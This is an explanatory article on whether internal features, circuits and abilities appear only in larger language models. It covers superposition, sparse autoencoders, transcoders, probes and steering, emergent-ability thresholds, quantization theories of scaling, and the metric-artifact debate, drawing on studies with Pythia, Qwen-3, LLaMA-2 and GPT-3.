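# Features and capabilities that appear only in larger language models

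## Features, model size and how internal structure is measured

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. Researchers who study the internals of these networks have reported several kinds of structure that appear in large models but are missing or rudimentary in small ones. They disagree about whether size creates this structure, small models already have it in a form that is hard to detect, or it depends mostly on training.

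In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen-3 models the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", preceded by one completed example of the same kind. The expected continuation is "an accountant", so the right article depends on a word the model has not yet produced. In the 14-billion-parameter model, they found internal features for "accountant" already active at the word "is". Across all the prompts that called for "an", this model had many such features active, while the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters had very few and always wrote "a".

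Several things could lie behind the difference:

- The small model does not represent the coming word at that point, so the feature is absent.
- The small model represents the word, but the method failed to pick it up. Hanna and Ameisen counted a feature only if it raised the probability of the expected word or if that word occurred in five of the ten texts that activate the feature most. A vaguer feature for "job in finance" could fail both tests.
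- The word is represented somewhere without affecting the article, and a method built to trace influence on the output may pass over it.
- The small model is heading for a different noun, such as "bookkeeper". This can be only part of the story, because the small models named the intended word at moderate rates once the researchers supplied "an".

Choosing between these explanations takes some knowledge of what size means, what a feature is, and what each instrument can register.

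### Size and loss

A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, most of that number is determined by the width *d*, which is the length of the vector that each token carries, and the depth *L*, which is the number of layers. A standard layer has about 12*d*² parameters. About a third are in attention, which moves information between tokens, and the rest are in a feed-forward network (often called an MLP), which processes each token separately. A model with 24 layers and a width of 2,048 therefore has about 1.2 billion parameters, and so does a model with 6 layers and a width of 4,096. Despite having the same parameter count, the first model has four times as many successive layers, and the second has vectors twice as long.

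Loss measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of *T* tokens it is

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

the average negative log probability of the token that actually came next. Its exponential, perplexity, is easier to picture: a loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, as if the model were choosing evenly among seven or so tokens each time.

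Loss tends to fall smoothly as models grow, though the reason remains open. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) links the trend to how features share space. In its small artificial models, when features are packed tightly, loss falls in nearly inverse proportion to width. Loss also depends on the amount of training text, how clean it is and how closely it resembles the test material, as well as on the split between width and depth and the settings of the training run. Later fine-tuning for conversation can change the loss on ordinary prose too. A difference between a small model and a large one may therefore reflect how well each was trained rather than its size. The Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI reduce this problem because they share a training corpus. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) studied seven of them, from 70 million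 to 6.9 billion parameters.

### The residual stream, features and superposition

Each token enters a transformer as a vector, and each layer adds something to it. Leaving out some details of normalisation, the update at layer ℓ is

$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + \text{attention output} + \text{feed-forward output}.$$

This running sum is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and writes to it, so information from an early layer stays available to later ones unless something overwrites it. After the last layer, the model scores each possible next token by comparing the final vector with that token's own vector.

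A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as the text being in French or a sentence being about to end. Researchers usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If features with directions *w*₁, *w*₂, … are present at strengths *x*₁, *x*₂, …, the stream contains the sum *x*₁*w*₁ + *x*₂*w*₂ + …. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered several definitions of "feature" and wrote with this one in mind: a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admitted that this is slightly circular. It is also awkward for comparing models of different sizes, because what counts as a feature in a small model then depends on what a larger model would represent.

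A space with *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to each other, yet a model can store more than *d* features if it tolerates some overlap. This is superposition. Take two dimensions and three features, with directions 120 degrees apart:

$$w_1=(1,0),\quad w_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\quad w_3=\left(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. The two negative readings are interference, and a function that sets negative numbers to zero removes them, leaving the correct answer. If features 1 and 2 are both active at that strength, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so each active feature is read at half its strength. If all three are active at that strength, the vectors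 cancel and the information is lost.

Storing more features than dimensions is useful when features seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, in a pentagon. A space with thousands of dimensions has far more nearly perpendicular directions than dimensions.

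A narrow model might drop a rare feature, or it might store the feature with so much interference that it is hard to isolate. Elhage and colleagues were unsure how far their toy networks generalise, but Gurnee and colleagues found an example in a real language model, the one-billion-parameter Pythia. No single neuron in it represented the phrase "social security". Three neurons in the same layer each responded to the phrase and to many unrelated ones, and their sum separated it almost perfectly from the other word combinations observed.

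### Reading features out of a model

A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that tries to undo superposition. Researchers freeze the language model, collect a great many activation vectors *h* from one place in it, and train the autoencoder to rewrite each vector as a short list of active entries from a long dictionary. The encoder computes a code *z*, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from it:

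$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The code is much longer than *h*, and *f* sets most of its entries to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error, commonly with a penalty on the size of the code:

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i |z_i|.$$

Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest entries. Each dictionary entry has an encoder vector, which determines when the entry becomes active, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it contributes to the reconstruction. The dictionaries are long even for small models. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) worked with 36,864 entries from one layer of SmolLM2, a small open model, and had another language model describe each entry from the 16 passages that activated it most.

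If a dictionary entry becomes active on passages about refrigeration and on little else, the model's activations contain a direction that correlates with refrigeration. Liu and Deng (2026) point out in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that such a description does not specify what would change in the model's computation if the entry were silenced. Failing to find an entry is even weaker evidence, because a dictionary's contents depend on its size. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports that larger dictionaries may add narrower composites of known concepts as well as concepts that smaller dictionaries missed, and *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) reports that features in wider dictionaries respond less reliably.

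A transcoder uses the same two equations as an autoencoder but has a different target. It takes the input of a feed-forward network and learns to reproduce that network's output, so it approximates a step of computation, while an autoencoder only represents a state in another form. With a transcoder at every layer and the attention patterns held fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear, so researchers can calculate it exactly and draw a circuit from the prompt through the features to the output. Hanna and Ameisen obtained the "accountant" result this way. Their transcoders had 163,840 dictionary entries per layer for every model size, so the low counts in the smallest models are unlikely to be due to a lack of dictionary space.

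Under the assumptions of the method, a feature on a strong path in such a circuit is a good candidate for a cause. A gap in the circuit may only mean that the transcoder fails to reproduce the part of the output that contains the missing piece. In a related task, the model had to choose between "is" and "are" before a number. Hanna and Ameisen found features for 1 more often than for larger numbers, but could not tell whether this was due to the models or the transcoders.

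To build a probe, a researcher first chooses a property, then labels examples of it and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the model's activations. The simplest kind subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones and uses the difference as the feature's direction. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) applied probes to true and false statements in the LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" classified statements about the meaning of Spanish words with over 95% accuracy. This transfer makes it less likely that the probes rely on a quirk of their training examples.

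A successful probe shows only that the information can be extracted from the model. A probe may fail even when the information is present, because it was applied to the wrong layer, tested for a simple direction where the model uses a more complicated code, or targeted the wrong category. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a larger model may replace one neuron for text in capitals with separate neurons for abbreviations, programming constants and shouting. A search for the single neuron would then be less successful in the larger model, even though that model draws finer distinctions.

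### Testing whether the model uses a feature

Researchers test whether a representation matters by changing it and observing the model's output. Ablation removes it, usually by setting an activation to zero. If the output gets worse in the relevant cases and stays the same elsewhere, the model was relying on the component. If nothing changes, the model may not use the component, or other components may carry the same information. Gurnee and colleagues ablated a single French-detecting neuron in Pythia models of different sizes. Loss on French text rose by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model, which has about 12,000 neurons, and by 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has about 524,000. The larger model probably has more than one way of detecting French, so the smaller increase doesn't show that it uses this information less.

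Patching replaces an activation from one run with the activation from another. Marks and Tegmark ran LLaMA-2-13B on a prompt that ended with the true statement that Toronto is in Canada and stored the residual stream at every token and layer. They ran the same prompt with Chicago in place of Toronto and swapped in one stored vector at a time, recording how far the model's answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". The swaps had an effect at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and at the point where the model gives its answer. A successful patch shows that the output depends on information at that location, but a failed patch is harder to interpret because the model may recover the same information from tokens that were not patched.

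Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations or amplifies a feature that is already there. Marks and Tegmark scored its effect on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a difference-of-averages direction scored 0.85. A direction from logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a classifier, scored 0.33 with the same training statements, though the two were about equally accurate as classifiers. A direction's accuracy as a classifier is therefore a poor guide to whether the model uses it. Successful steering does not prove that the model normally uses the direction either, since Hanna and Ameisen found that strong enough steering can force a word into a sentence where it does not fit. When steering fails, the direction, the layer or the strength may be wrong.

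### Behaviour, representation and causal use

"Appears only in larger models" can be a claim about how models behave, what they represent internally, or which of those representations affect their output. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others.

In the Qwen-3 experiment, the two smallest models never chose "an", the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models chose it correctly some of the time, and the 14-billion-parameter model did so in over 80% of the cases that required it. These results describe the models' output and don't show what happens inside them. On the "is" or "are" task, the small models wrote "are" before the number 1, although the number itself was right. They could do the subtraction, but the result did not affect the verb that came before it.

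Testing a claim about how a model represents something requires measuring its internal activations. Marks and Tegmark plotted LLaMA-2's activations for statements comparing two numbers, using the directions in which the activations varied most. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the statements clustered by surface details, such as whether the word "eighty" occurred. In the 70-billion-parameter model, true statements separated from false ones along a common direction, whether the wording was "larger than" or "smaller than". This is evidence of a change with size, but the plot shows only the most prominent directions, so a weak direction separating true from false statements in the small model would not be visible.

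A model can represent information without using it to produce its output. Hanna and Ameisen asked several models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal. In some of the models, a probe could predict the animal fairly well before the sentence began. When the researchers patched in activations from a prompt that had led to a different animal, fewer than 10% of the continuations switched to that animal. The patch covered only one token position, so some of the relevant information may lie elsewhere, but the probe result alone would have made causal use seem much more likely.

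In the mid-sized Qwen-3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, features representing the upcoming noun were often weak or missing when the model wrongly wrote "a". Where some were active, multiplying their strength by five made "an" much more likely, while amplifying randomly chosen features did not help. These models therefore already had the link from noun to article, and they failed at least partly because the noun features were too weak. Someone looking only at the output might have concluded that the whole mechanism first appears at 14 billion parameters.

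Studies differ in what they count as a large model. A model with about 7 billion parameters is the largest that Gurnee and colleagues examined but the smallest in Marks and Tegmark's comparison. Most work with sparse autoencoders uses open models of modest size. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) covers GPT-2 Small, which has a little over 100 million parameters, along with Gemma 3 models, Mistral-7B and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Hanna and Ameisen describe their study as the largest on feature circuits in open models, and it stops at 14 billion parameters because they lacked transcoders for larger models. Probes need less compute and have been used on models with up to 70 billion parameters. Developers of frontier models generally don't disclose parameter counts, and outside researchers cannot inspect the activations. Anthropic's researchers have traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku,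 but the company has not disclosed that model's size, so the result can't be compared by parameter count with those from open models.

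## The view that larger models contain structure that small models lack

A small model has limited room for features. Researchers who hold this view expect training to favor the features that reduce the loss most, so some structure can appear only in models large enough to fit other features as well. On this view, transcoders found so few features for "accountant" in the smallest Qwen-3 models because those models had few, and a better transcoder would not have found many more.

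### Emergent abilities

The best-known version of the idea concerns behaviour. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Performance stays near the level of random guessing until models pass some threshold of scale, then rises steeply, so extrapolating from the small models would have predicted continued failure. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a later survey, counts 137 abilities on Wei and colleagues' list.

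On a set of arithmetic problems, mostly three-digit addition and subtraction, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without any such change.

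These thresholds describe models from 2020 to 2022 and are not fixed properties of the tasks. The thresholds for GPT-3 and LaMDA differed by a factor of five on the same arithmetic, and Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower them. They also found that small models' loss on the correct answers improved with size while their accuracy was still at chance. The objection that the choice of metric creates the jump starts from this finding.

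Wei and colleagues thought there were few compelling explanations for emergence. They suggested that the number of layers a model needs may grow at least in proportion to the number of successive steps in a problem, and that more parameters let a model memorise more facts.

The interpretability version of the view goes further and holds that a model's capacity limits which features it can represent, and that abstract features appear only in larger models because simpler and more common ones take priority. Its supporters can cite Anthropic's finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku has a larger share of features common to several languages than a smaller model does. Two theories support this version, one based on a model's width and the other on its parameter count.

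### When a network drops a feature

When trained, the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues either dropped a feature, stored it in superposition, or gave it its own dimension. The simplest case has two features and one dimension. Suppose each feature is active with probability *p*, independently of the other, and its strength when active is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The loss weights errors on the first feature by 1 and errors on the second by that feature's importance, *I*.

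If the network drops a feature, the best it can do is always output that feature's average, which leaves an expected squared error of *p*/3 − *p*²/4. If it stores the two features in opposite directions, it makes an error only when both are active. The error on each is then equal to the strength of the weaker one, with a mean square of 1/6. The three options therefore cost:

$$\text{drop the second: } I\left(\tfrac{p}{3}-\tfrac{p^2}{4}\right),\qquad \text{drop the first: } \tfrac{p}{3}-\tfrac{p^2}{4},\qquad \text{store both: } (1+I)\,\tfrac{p^2}{6}.$$

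When each feature is active half the time, the model minimizes loss by dropping the second feature if its importance is below 2/3, storing both if it is between 2/3 and 3/2, and storing only the second if it is above 3/2. When each is active only 10% of the time, storing both gives the lowest loss for any importance from about 0.06 to 17.5. If both are always active, storing both never gives a lower loss than storing one. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each combination of importance and sparsity and found the same three outcomes, with sharp boundaries between them.

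A network can store more features when all of them are rare, but it leaves out features that are rarer than the rest first, because omitting them adds little to its loss. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) shows both effects in the same kind of network at a larger scale, with 10,000 features, of which about 50 were active at a time. When all the features had the same statistics, narrow networks still represented some at full strength and almost none of the others. Wider networks represented more features, until every feature was included. When the features differed in frequency, the networks represented the frequent ones first and the rarest last.

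The width at which everything fits follows from the same trade-off. The cost of dropping a feature does not depend on width, while interference falls as width grows. With *n* features and an average of *E* active at once, Guo and colleagues derive a critical width of

$$m^{*}\sim E\,\log\frac{n}{E}.$$

For the main setting, this gives about 265 times a constant of order one, so a few hundred dimensions are enough for 10,000 features.

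This result supports the view only for models below the critical width. Above it, small and large models represent the same features, and larger models only have less interference. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* places language models above the critical width. It reports that loss there varies inversely with width, largely regardless of how common each feature is, and a fit to open models gave an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that the supporting measurements treat tokens as the features and cover only the part of the model that scores the next token. They do not show what drives the loss elsewhere in the network. A model could have a vector for every token and still lack a feature for something more abstract.

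There is some evidence that networks trained to imitate a language model drop features. Guo and colleagues cite Sarkar and Deka (2026), who found that the loss of such networks stops falling at a certain point when they are too narrow, and attributed this to discarded features. Compression can also preserve a great deal. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a five-layer model with very wide feed-forward layers in which only eight neurons are active at a time, so that each neuron has a fairly clear meaning. When they compressed one of these layers into an ordinary dense layer, each dense neuron combined about 150 of the original neurons.

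### Skills learned in order of use

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, start from skills instead of directions. They suppose that predicting text breaks down into a long list of indivisible pieces of knowledge or ability, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a small algorithm, and a model has either learned it or not. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, so well-trained models learn them in the same order, and larger models get further down the list. The last assumption is that the frequency with which text calls for the *k*-th quantum follows a power law:

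$$p_k\propto k^{-(1+\alpha)}.$$

Suppose also that each prediction depends on one quantum and that every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount where it applies. A model with the first *n* quanta then loses out only on predictions that need a later one. Adding up their frequencies gives

$$L_n-L_\infty\propto\sum_{k>n}k^{-(1+\alpha)}\approx\frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha},$$

where *L*∞ is the loss of a model that has learned everything on the list.

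If α = 0.5, frequencies fall as *k*^(−1.5). A model with 10,000 skills then has a remaining loss smaller by a factor of √10 (about 3.2) than a model with 1,000.

| Skills learned | How often text calls for the last one | Predictions that need a missing skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 83,000 | 2.4% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 2.6 million | 0.77% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 83 million | 0.24% |

The 9,000 added skills are all rarer than the first 1,000, and together they matter for less than 2% of predictions. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the second model needs to be ten times as large as the first.

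Real language models improve much more slowly than this. For the first six Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083. At that rate, ten times as many skills would cut the loss by a factor of only 1.2, and halving it would take about 4,000 times as many.

To learn a skill, a model needs enough examples of it as well as enough parameters. Michaud and colleagues treated these two limits separately. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) combines them, so that the number of skills depends jointly on parameters and the amount of distinct text, since repeating text adds no new rare skills. Enlarging a model without giving it more varied text may therefore add very little.

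The original theory also leaves a gap in the argument about abstract features. It orders skills by use, and an abstract skill is not necessarily a rare one. A representation of negation that works in every language would be useful all the time. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, offer a revision that could fill the gap. In their version, the next skill a network learns is the one with the highest ratio

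$$\omega_q=\frac{p_q}{\kappa_q},$$

where *p* is the share of examples that need the skill and κ is the difficulty of learning it given what the network has already learned. Their illustration is the function *x*⁸, which is hard to learn from scratch but easy for a network that can already square a number. A frequently used abstraction could come late if it depends on many other skills.

The revised theory describes the order in which a network learns during training. Extending it to model size requires assuming that a model with too little capacity stops partway through the same sequence. Minniti and colleagues also found that the sequence depends on the data. They trained networks on logical tasks, some of which could build on others. When examples of the composite tasks were about as common as examples of their components, the networks learned the components first. When the composite examples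 were five times as common, the networks learned most of the composite tasks before their components, apparently by a direct shortcut.

### Abrupt steps in a smooth curve

Average loss can fall smoothly as networks get larger, even if each skill appears abruptly at a certain size. Michaud and colleagues tested this with an artificial task made of 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. Each subtask was to determine whether the sum of three particular bits in a string of 100 was odd or even. They trained networks with between 10 and 500 hidden neurons. Networks failed at a given subtask until they reached roughly a certain size, then succeeded. Average loss followed an approximate power law because the subtasks became solvable at different sizes and each had only a small weight in the average.

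Minniti and colleagues measured the same smoothing over the course of training. With 64 subtasks, the drop in average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the drop for the median subtask.

In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report the largest test on real text. They trained 60 models with roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens each, and compared the models' losses on individual tokens in a fixed set of texts. The loss on a token typically stayed level, dropped within a limited range of model sizes, and levelled off again. They could reproduce the slope of the total loss curve from the positions of these drops alone. They also tuned the training settings separately at each size, which makes it less likely that the drops come from poor training of the small models.

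The work by Wang and colleagues is good evidence that a smooth average can hide more localised gains. It is weaker evidence for discrete skills, because they fitted every token with an S-shaped curve, a method designed to find one main drop in loss. Michaud and colleagues had inspected many individual tokens in the Pythia models and found that loss usually improved at several model sizes, with a single sharp drop only in some cases. Since they had one training run per size, some of the sharp drops could be noise.

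### What this predicts for a feature catalogue

If the view is right, a catalogue of a small model's features is also a partial catalogue of a larger model's. Nearly all of the small model's features should appear in the larger model, and the features found only in the larger model should mostly be rarer or build on many others.

Such a catalogue could cover most of what the large model does while listing few of its features. In the example with α = 0.5, a complete catalogue of the smaller model contains a tenth of the larger model's skills, but these account for about 98% of the larger model's skill use. With the exponent measured in Pythia, the figure is about 83%. The catalogue would be least useful to someone looking for rare behaviour.

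The prediction that features carry over unchanged may be wrong. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a larger model may replace one neuron for capital letters with several more specific ones, which would reorganise existing features as well as add new ones. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that larger models might learn something quite different from what small ones learn.

A dictionary that is too small would also miss rare features. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) apply the same reasoning to the number of entries in a sparse autoencoder. If each feature needs one entry, a dictionary with *N* entries picks up the *N* most common features. But some features vary along a circle or another continuous shape, and an autoencoder may keep reducing its error by using more and more entries for different parts of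 that shape. In a simulation with one such feature, a dictionary with 100 million entries picked up only 3 million features. The researchers do not know whether this happens in practice. If it does, dictionaries would miss rare features even when the model represents them.

### The difficulty of observing a skill

The main weakness of the theory is that researchers infer skills from losses and gradients rather than observing them directly. Michaud and colleagues tried to find these skills, or quanta, by grouping tokens whose prediction errors would change the model's parameters in similar ways. They clustered 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well, and many of the groups made sense, such as one of tokens that continued a numerical sequence. But similar gradients are only a proxy for a shared mechanism, and the method assumed that each token depends on a single skill,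 which the researchers considered unlikely.

The cluster sizes gave only a rough check on the power law. When plotted by rank, they fell with a slope of −1.24, while the Pythia losses implied a slope of −1.08. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the two figures are compatible, but ten times as many skills would cut the loss by a factor of 1.7 at the first slope and only 1.2 at the second. The method took too much computation to use on larger models, so they also could not check whether a larger Pythia model has the same clusters plus additional ones, as it should if the view is correct.

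Losses on individual tokens cannot easily refute the theory either, because it attributes a sudden improvement at one model size to a single skill and a gradual improvement to many skills. Michaud and colleagues concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) supports one part of the theory by deriving a power law of subtasks from assumptions about the data, but its model suggests that networks learn skills gradually and in parallel. A small model would then have learned many skills partially.

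Other work criticizes the theory for treating skills as independent. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the theory barely addresses how skills depend on one another, and that the quanta found after training often do not correspond to anything interpretable. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory accurately predicts how parameter count affects loss but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. The paper proposes an alternative in which skills are learned one after another, like falling dominoes.

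Minniti and colleagues have come closer to identifying the units themselves. They trained a three-layer transformer on 300 examples to turn numerals into English number names, and extracted 13 candidate quanta from how it changed during training. A simplified model built from these candidates matched the transformer's next word 84.7% of the time. Candidates that appeared later were generally used less often, as the theory predicts. But number names follow a short, known procedure, and Minniti and colleagues have not yet tried the method on ordinary text or on a large language model.

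## The view that most structure is present early and grows gradually

Other researchers think that small models already contain weak or noisy versions of most of the structure found in large ones, and that this structure strengthens gradually as models grow. If so, thresholds such as the one at 13 billion parameters for arithmetic in GPT-3 would come mainly from how researchers score the models. Both sides accept that large models can do things that small ones can't. They disagree about whether small models lack the ability or feature altogether or have too little of it for tests to detect.

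### How a score can turn gradual progress into a jump

If the answer to an arithmetic problem has five tokens and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all five right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.002 | 3.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 2.0 |
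| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |

Each step in the table reduces the number of wrong tokens by 1.5, but accuracy on whole answers hardly changes in the first step and rises by 51 percentage points in the second.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many reported thresholds arise this way. In their illustration, the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters *N*, so for an answer of *L* tokens

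$$p(N)=\exp\!\left(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\right),\qquad \text{accuracy}\approx p(N)^{L}=\exp\!\left(-L\,(N/c)^{\alpha}\right),$$

where *c* is a positive constant and α is negative. Nothing in the formula changes abruptly at any particular size. Plotted against the logarithm of *N*, however, accuracy stays near zero and then climbs steeply, especially for long answers. A short test exaggerates the flat part. At 0.3 per token, a model solves about one problem in 400, so on a test of 100 problems it will most likely score zero.

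Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real models' errors are not independent, so they checked the argument on four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. Accuracy showed the familiar jump when the answer had four or five digits. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to reach the right answer, and found that performance improved smoothly with model size. With a larger set of test problems, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact accuracy.

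Jumps on multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, because each answer is a single choice. The usual score is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. With two options, raising the correct option's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the score from 0 to 1. The Brier score, here the squared difference between that probability and 1, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24. Over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, appeared under either multiple-choice grading or exact matching. When Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score for the multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA had shown jumps, the jumps disappeared.

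They also deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of them. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs. As the networks grew, the average error fell smoothly, but the share of photographs rebuilt with an error below a chosen cutoff rose suddenly. Transformers that classified handwritten characters improved gradually when scored on single images, but appeared to acquire the ability abruptly when the score required several correct labels in a row.

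These experiments show that a metric can create a threshold, but not that metrics created every reported threshold. Schaeffer and colleagues make only the first claim, and say that language models may still have emergent abilities.

### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Jason Wei, first author on the 2022 emergent abilities paper, thinks exact accuracy is often the right measure. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, he gives the example of asking a chatbot for 15 + 23. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but the user wants 38. Wei had also seen no substantial evidence that smoother scores could predict when exact accuracy would rise.

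Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares emergent abilities to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumps get steadily higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Reasoning is often similar, since one wrong step can ruin everything after it. Researchers may not know beforehand which steps a task requires, so they could forecast a larger model's loss correctly without knowing which new tasks it will solve.

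This is a good reason to take thresholds in behaviour seriously. It is a weak objection to gradual growth inside the model, because models on either side of the threshold may use the same mechanism with slightly different reliability.

Tasks where performance still jumps under continuous metrics are a bigger problem for the gradual view. Wei points to transliteration into the International Phonetic Alphabet, where the loss has a large kink as models grow. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* adds modular arithmetic, questions about the periodic table, and translation between French and English. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that thresholds on two exam-style benchmarks remained when performance was measured with the Brier score. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, argues in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language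 Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* that jumps also occur in one-step predictions, so chaining several steps together can't explain all of them.

The search of BIG-Bench may also have missed some jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues screened the benchmark with an emergence score, which divides the total change in performance by the typical change between neighbouring model sizes. The survey gives the example of four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. Their emergence score would be 8.5, below the threshold Schaeffer and colleagues used, despite the jump from 20% to 90%.

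Repeated training runs provide cleaner evidence because they show how much of a jump is due to chance. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports on Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with each size trained ten times from different random starting values. In one task, the model saw the numbers 1 to 9, then 1 to 8, and had to predict another 9. The probability of the right token, which is a continuous measure, stayed very low and then rose sharply between two saved checkpoints. The models learned the relevant attention patterns at the same point.

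All ten runs at 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Some runs of the smaller models learned it and others never did. The small models therefore had enough capacity for the mechanism, which counts against a strict size threshold, but they did not acquire it gradually. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found a similar split in models trained on addition. Runs fell into two clusters even when the researchers scored each model by its highest loss on any answer token.

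*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. But even a real, sudden drop in loss can follow gradual change inside the network. Windows on Theory describes an experiment by Barak and colleagues (2022) in which networks learned to tell whether the sum of certain bits was odd or even. Error and loss fell suddenly, but the weights on the relevant bits had been growing more gradually. Output scores alone therefore can't show whether a network's internal structure developed suddenly or gradually.

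### Mechanisms that recur across sizes

If large models mostly strengthen what small ones have, researchers should find the same mechanisms in models of very different sizes. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for shared mechanisms in Pythia models with between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters, using checkpoints from throughout training on 300 billion tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when they corrupted all activations outside the circuit.

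The most closely analysed task was completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. In Pythia-160M, some attention heads detect that John has occurred twice. Others use this information to steer attention away from John. A final group either copies Mary to the output or lowers the probability of John.

Tigges and colleagues tested each step of the algorithm by disabling the heads responsible and comparing the damage with the damage from disabling every component that could have contributed. These heads generally accounted for more than half of the effect, and the final group for more than 70%. The same broad algorithm appeared in all the models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, although the 160-million-parameter model lacked one type of head for detecting repeated names. The 70-million-parameter model did not learn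 the task.

The mechanisms also appeared after similar amounts of training text in models of different sizes. Most models acquired induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed last time, soon after 2 billion tokens. The heads that copy the right name appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens. Individual heads were less stable than the algorithm they implemented. One head in Pythia-160M began copying names after 4 billion tokens and stopped at 30 billion, and other heads took over. Larger models tended to use more components for the same task, and the correlation between model size and circuit size was 0.6 to 0.9.

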